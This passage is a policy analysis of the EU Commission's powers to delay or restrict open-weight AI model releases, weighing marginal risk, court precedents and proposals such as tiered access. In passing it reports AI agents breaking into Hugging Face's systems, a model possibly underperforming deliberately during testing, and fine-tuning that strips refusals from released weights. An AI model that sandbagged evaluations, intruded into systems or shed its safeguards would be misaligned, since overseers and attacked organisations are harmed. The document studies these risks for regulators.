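The Commission could also restrict unassessed uses of the pesticides, but only if it could reasonably assume that their risks were similar to those of the assessed uses. For spraying on leaves, the judges accepted one explanation of how the pesticide would spread through the plant and found the evidence for another too weak. By analogy, the Commission could probably apply test results for one model to a slightly modified version, but it could not use a worrying result on a cyber test as evidence that the model helps people make biological weapons.

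The ban on outdoor use of the pesticides by amateur gardeners is the part of *Bayer* most similar to a restriction on open weights. In an EU survey, 34% of people read the instructions on pesticide labels only sometimes or never, and nobody supervises amateurs. The court accepted that the Commission could take this into account. People who download weights are just as hard to supervise, and some of them intend to misuse the model.

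Bayer complained that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approved products on slight evidence (Insurance Journal, 2021). The Commission would have less freedom with AI models. Once it raises reasonable doubt about a pesticide, the producer must show that the product meets the approval criteria. AI models need no approval, so a court might not shift the burden of proof to their providers in the same way.

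A court would also be unlikely to accept the precautionary principle as a substitute for the conditions in the AI rules, such as the prima facie breach required for interim measures.

The precautionary principle developed mainly in health and environmental law, so the Commission could invoke it more easily against a model that helps people make pathogens than against one that helps them steal data. Signatories to the Code of Practice have less room to object, because in the safety chapter's recitals they recognise the principle's importance for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess fully.

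### Marginal risk and the lag behind closed models

A restriction can prevent only the marginal risk of a release. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, that risk is close to zero and the restriction achieves very little. It is then hard to call the restriction suitable, and harder to justify the burden it places on the developer.

Marginal risk is likely to be greatest when a company publishes a model as good as the best closed ones, because doing so gives everyone abilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The length of that wait depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap was roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. They wrote in July 2025 that it had narrowed, with open models catching up within a few months.

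Epoch's range is now too old to decide a case, and newer comparisons give conflicting results. Kimi K3 beat leading closed models on one coding leaderboard, while Mistral Large 4, released three months later, trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 by a wide margin on a test of coding agents. A court would learn more from the gap between an open and a closed model on the dangerous task itself, measured after fine-tuning both to remove their refusals.

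The lag also limits how long a ban is useful. If other developers will publish an equally capable model in four months, a permanent ban prevents about four months of extra risk. A four-month delay would prevent as much risk and restrict the developer less, so the permanent ban would fail the necessity requirement.

The Commission could reasonably reply that small increases add up, and that no restriction would ever be worthwhile if every developer could point to the next release. Suppose the best downloadable model completes 25 of 100 simulated break-ins, and five successive releases each add 3, raising the total to 40. In *Bayer*, the court accepted that political institutions decide what level of risk society should tolerate, so the Commission could set a fixed ceiling as well as comparing models with each other. It would still have to show that stopping one developer made a difference,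 which is difficult if developers outside its reach keep publishing.

Whether open models add much risk is also disputed. CDT Europe told the drafters of the Code that there was no clear evidence of a significant marginal risk from current or imminent models for cyber-attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The studies it cited were from 2024 and are badly out of date on cyber-attacks, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face's systems. But that incident involved closed models and does not show how much risk an open release would add.

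### Four measures before release

Suppose a developer sells access to a model with systemic risk through a filtered API and plans to upload the weights in two weeks. Suppose also that testers working for the AI Office use the model to attempt 100 simulated break-ins into hospital networks.

| What an attacker uses | Break-ins completed |
| --- | --- |
| The new model through the developer's API | 10 |
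| The best model already available for download, after fine-tuning | 25 |
| The new model's weights, after fine-tuning | 40 |
| A version trained without most hacking material, after fine-tuning | 27 |

Publishing the weights would add 15 break-ins to those attackers can already carry out. Publishing the filtered version would add only 2, but the developer needs eight weeks to train it. The testers expect another company to publish an equally capable model in about four months. This analysis assumes that their tests are sound and that the Commission has a valid power to order each measure.

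The Commission could require the developer to publish a warning with the test results and instructions for building filters. This would place little burden on the developer and help hospitals prepare, so it is the easiest measure to defend. But it would not stop an attacker from fine-tuning the weights, so a court should not treat it as an equally effective alternative to the stronger measures.

**An eight-week delay** would give the developer time to train the filtered version and hospitals time to fix the flaws that the testers exploited. The API would stay open, so the developer would keep its customers. Of the measures that would seriously reduce the risk, this is probably the easiest to defend. But if the Commission could not explain what would change in those eight weeks, it would only be postponing the same release.

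An order could bar the developer from publishing the weights but let it keep selling API access. Attackers would then be limited to 10 break-ins with this model, fewer than they can already manage with another. The order would be a real burden for customers who want to run the model on their own hardware, and for a developer whose business depends on them.

The Commission could defend the order for about four months if it covered only the original weights and let vetted researchers and security teams have them. An order that also covered the filtered version would be much harder to justify because publishing that version would add so little risk.

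A **full ban** would stop the developer from offering the model in any form, including through the API. This would fail the necessity requirement, because the API gives attackers less than they already have, so keeping the weights private would protect hospitals equally well. That might change if customers could easily bypass the API's filters and complete 40 break-ins, or if the model had repeatedly escaped the developer's control.

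### The same measures ten days after release

Now suppose the Commission acts ten days after the upload, when others have copied the weights to several sites. A warning is still easy to defend and may be more useful than before, because hospitals now face the risk. The other measures are weaker.

The Commission can no longer delay the release of the original weights, but it could delay an update. If the next version completed 55 break-ins, the Commission could defend a delay on much the same grounds it could have used for the original.

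An order to delete the official files and offer the model only through the API would do little to stop attackers who already have copies, though it might make the model harder for casual users to find. A measure does not have to work perfectly to be suitable. In *A2B Connect*, the internet providers argued that people could still reach the banned Russian content, and they lost. But the Council had at least required every operator to block it. The Commission's case would depend on how many copies were in circulation and whether the main hosting sites were willing to remove them, and it would probably weaken every day.

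A full ban would be even harder to defend after release than before it, because it could increase the risk. Closing the API would push customers from a filtered service that allows 10 break-ins towards unfiltered copies that allow 40. Honest customers would not attack anyone, but some of them would run the model without adequate safeguards, and the developer would lose its only way of seeing how people use the model.

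### Facts that would change the result

The score of the best downloadable model matters most. If it were 5 instead of 25, publishing the weights would add 35 break-ins, and the Commission would have a strong case for keeping the weights private. The Commission would struggle to defend even the eight-week delay if the score were 40, because publishing would then add nothing.

The expected date of a comparable release matters for similar reasons. If nobody were likely to match the model for two years, the Commission could defend a much longer restriction, provided it reviewed the order regularly. If a rival planned to release a comparable model next week, the order would hurt one developer for almost no benefit.

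The balance depends partly on the kind of harm. While its case was pending, Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban on its antibiotic. The president of the court refused because economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999). If tests showed that the weights would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and no downloadable model gave similar help, the developer's lost revenue would count for little. A full ban might then be defensible if people could still use the model through the API.

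The evidence could also change after the Commission acts. Judges assess a measure on the facts when the authority adopted it, as the General Court repeated in *A2B Connect*. A rival's upload a month later would therefore not make the original order unlawful, but it would give the developer a strong argument against extending it.

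## Arguments for stronger and for narrower powers

In July 2026, a group of researchers, civil society organisations and politicians urged the Commission to use its powers over models early and in full, shortly before those powers began to apply. In April, CCIA Europe had asked the Commission to drop one of the powers from the draft implementing regulation and limit several others. Both sides were arguing about advanced models in general, but the dispute matters more for open-weight models because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

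### Control before publication

People who want stronger powers worry that evidence of danger will arrive too late, because a regulator that waits for proof of harm has in effect already allowed the release. Özcan and colleagues, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warn that without testing in advance, people may discover that a model was dangerous only after someone has misused it.

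The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the July letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, as did several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. The signatories wanted the Commission to use its existing powers over models with systemic risk as soon as concerns arose. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes their argument that the credibility of the rules depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. They had some reason to fear that the Commission would hold back, since President Trump was threatening retaliation over an €890 million fine that the EU planned for Google under another law.

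Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six months end on 2 February 2027. By early December 2026, the Commission had asked companies for information but does not appear to have gone further. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, had already criticised enforcement as falling short of what he wanted, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

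Touzet suggested starting with cyber risks at the few developers with the most capable models. She added that the Office should not ignore biological risks just because nobody has seen a warning shot yet.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, told The Next Web that the institute wants companies to take "preventive action". In Uuk's comments on the draft regulation, the institute asked for broader interim measures and for evaluators to get a version of the model from before the developer added safeguards, as well as the finished one. It also asked for the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to have the power to impose penalties that grow until a company complies.

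Uuk also wanted the Commission to keep complainants' names confidential, because a developer could cut off a company that complained about its model. Confidentiality matters less for open weights because the developer cannot take away a copy that the company runs itself, though the company might still depend on the developer for the next version.

### Tiered release, longer notice and prior approval

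Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system, in which a developer may open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. The developer could then make a "safety case", a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. The result would determine who gets the weights:

- Anyone could download a model below the risk thresholds.
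- If a model exceeded them but was valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. The databases dbGaP and UK Biobank already control access to genetic and health data in this way.
- Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that never gives them the files.

The think tank accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel expect such a system to develop from both voluntary standards and binding law.

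Verified downloads are the weakest part of the proposal. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. Suppose 200 laboratories hold a model and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it would need to support researchers who want to change the model or study its internals.

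There appears to be no detailed proposal for longer notice or prior approval of open weights in the EU. A longer notice period could require a signatory to the Code to send the AI Office its full Model Report some weeks before release, instead of up to 15 business days afterwards. In the earlier example of a developer that plans to upload its weights on 12 April 2027, six weeks' notice would move the deadline for the report from 3 May to 1 March. The Office would then have just enough time before release to ask questions, wait two weeks for answers and test the model for 20 business days.

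The Code sets the deadline for the Model Report, so the Commission could probably introduce a longer notice period there without amending the Act. The change would apply only to the Code's signatories, which do not include the main Chinese open-weight developers.

Under prior approval, a developer would submit its evidence and keep the weights private until the Commission agreed to the release, much as a pesticide producer must wait for approval. The requirement would apply to every developer, but the European Parliament and Council would have to change the Act to introduce it.

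A notice period and prior approval differ in practice when officials fall behind. With a notice period, the developer publishes on schedule even if nobody has tested the model. Prior approval delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, possibly for a long time given the size of the Office's safety unit. EU merger control offers a compromise, in which companies must wait for clearance but receive it automatically if the Commission misses its deadline.

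### The case for narrower powers

Open models let start-ups, teachers and governments use tools they could not otherwise get, and let independent researchers test the models directly. Özcan and colleagues make this point too, although they want more control over releases. Nobody has measured the economic benefit well. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2021 Commission study that valued open science at €65–95 billion a year for the EU economy, but that figure is of little use for estimating the benefit of open model weights.

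Another argument for narrower powers is European independence. Mistral presents open weights as a way for France to control its own AI. If the EU makes open release too difficult, European companies may have fewer alternatives to American services. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told The Next Web that Europe still lacks the capital to finance its own models. If he is right, lighter duties alone would do little for independence.

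De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that, because developers lose control of published weights, legal duties to monitor or control a model burden open-weight developers disproportionately and implicitly favour closed ones.

He was writing about the third draft of the Code. The final version addresses part of this criticism by letting signatories use outside evidence to monitor published models. Supporters of stronger powers would say the remaining burden is fair because the developer chose to give up control.

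De Gregorio would restrict specific capabilities, such as reliably writing working exploits for critical software flaws, and leave the rest of the model open. In one version, developers would publish the core weights and license the sensitive parts only to vetted users. He calls this technically challenging. It may not be possible for many models, because training spreads an ability across the weights instead of storing it in a part that developers can remove.

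Open-source organisations made a related case before the Act became law. In July 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked legislators not to regulate people merely for sharing components in public repositories, and to make duties for large models proportionate to different ways of developing them. The Act's open-source exemptions gave them part of what they wanted, but only for models without systemic risk.

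Companies have also complained that the rules are unclear. Meta cited legal uncertainty as a reason for not signing the Code. In July 2025, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, including on the duties for general-purpose models, and blamed "unclear, overlapping" regulation, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Mistral's chief executive was among them. Privacy and consumer groups opposed any delay, according to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. The duties for models took effect on time, and Mistral later published the weights of Large 4, so the uncertainty did not stop Europe's best-known open-weight developer. It may have discouraged smaller companies that never announced plans for a release.

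CCIA Europe wants clearer limits on what the Commission can demand. It asked the Commission to delete interim measures, treat access to a model as a last resort, prefer an API when it does need access, and let providers keep logging during evaluations. Its main concern is security, because each outside expert with access to unpublished weights is another target for thieves. This concern is weaker for a developer that plans to publish its weights soon than for one that has decided to keep them private.

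The association argues that the draft goes further than Article 92, but its quotation of the article omits the mention of source code. That mention shows that the legislators expected officials to need more than an API in some cases. Uuk also cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which the testers could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. He argues that detecting this requires deeper access.

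### How much risk a release adds

Both sides can draw support from what happened after OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI had concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Someone who favours narrower powers could argue that stopping OpenAI would therefore have achieved very little. Özcan and colleagues instead conclude that the baseline for comparison with existing models keeps changing, and that developers need a common standard.

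Some of the available tests do not settle this. De Gregorio cites a multiple-choice test of offensive cyber knowledge in which DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of questions correctly. He acknowledges that such tests are limited, since someone can know the right answer and still fail to carry out an attack.

A trial with people would be more useful. Researchers could give one group of novices a new model's fine-tuned weights and another group only the tools that were already available, then compare how many in each group completed a realistic but harmless task. A large difference should persuade opponents of restrictions that the release adds risk. If competent researchers found no difference for several new models in a row, supporters of restrictions should accept that they had overestimated the risk. A lack of known attacks would be weaker evidence of low risk, because investigators often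 cannot trace an attack to a particular downloaded model.

### Whether safeguards on weights can hold

Hugging Face hosts thousands of modified models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Users can also accidentally weaken safeguards when fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, and standard tests may not detect the change.

Developers are working on sturdier methods, including training models to resist tampering and "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker. Filtering the training data has worked better in tests, but on models much smaller than those with systemic risk.

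A test could give several independent teams two months each and a large computing budget to restore a dangerous ability to a frontier-sized model. If they all failed, supporters of stronger powers should be much more willing to allow the model's release, at least with respect to that ability. If one team succeeded in an afternoon, developers should stop citing the safeguard as a reason to publish. Neither result would matter much to someone who thinks the model is harmless even without safeguards, so this test is relevant only for models that the first kind of test has found dangerous.

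### Whether EU action changes what Europeans can get

If the Commission stopped Mistral from releasing a model, Europeans could still download Chinese ones. Critics of stronger powers can argue that the EU would lose its own developers without becoming any safer. Supporters can reply that developers usually publish the same files for the whole world, so a company that postponed a release at the Commission's request would postpone it for everyone. Alibaba and Xiaomi have enough business in Europe to take such a request seriously, but DeepSeek may not.

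The image models that Meta excluded from the EU in 2024 offer a partial test of whether restrictions that apply only in the EU limit access. Hugging Face could compare European downloads of these models, including copies under other accounts, with European downloads of similar models that had no such restriction. If the exclusion made hardly any difference, supporters of stronger powers should expect less from EU-only restrictions. Critics should concede that the EU has real influence if a developer such as Moonshot delayed a worldwide upload because the Commission had asked it for more tests.

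### Who pays for a mistake

The Commission can make two kinds of mistake. It can allow a dangerous release, in which case strangers bear most of the harm, or it can delay a harmless one at the expense of the developer and its users. As a rough guide, a delay is worthwhile if:

p × H > C

A delay is worthwhile if the cost of the serious harm it might prevent, multiplied by the probability that it prevents that harm, exceeds the cost of the delay. If the harm would cost €10 billion and the delay €50 million, that probability must be above 0.5%. Two reasonable people who estimated it at 1% and 0.1% would reach opposite conclusions, and they could not determine from current tests which estimate is right.

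The formula also leaves out that publishing a model is irreversible, whereas delaying publication usually is not. This favours waiting when the evidence is about to improve. The case for waiting is weaker when the developer is a start-up that would run out of money in the meantime.

Some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act, which could make developers pay more of the cost of harm. But De Gregorio would offer developers protection from liability or tax credits if they test their models properly and publish the results. The two ideas could work together if the protection depended on tests that outsiders had checked.

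The Commission's record should eventually help settle how much power it ought to have. Critics would have less reason to fear mistaken restrictions if the Commission published its evaluations, as Uuk asked, and later events mostly confirmed them. But if it repeatedly delayed models that turned out to be harmless, supporters should want a higher standard of evidence before it acts.

### Plans to change the rules

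As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed any change to its powers over models. In late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's October newsletter. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the existing Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

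The EU is also continuing to simplify its digital rules. The Council has agreed a position on a further proposal, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes as covering data protection, privacy and cybersecurity. That description does not mention the powers over models.

Smaller changes may come sooner. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, and its request for 38 more staff depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Supporters of stronger powers could use the Code's first review, due by the summer of 2027, to ask for Model Reports before release, and open-weight developers could ask for clearer guidance on what they must monitor once others run their models.
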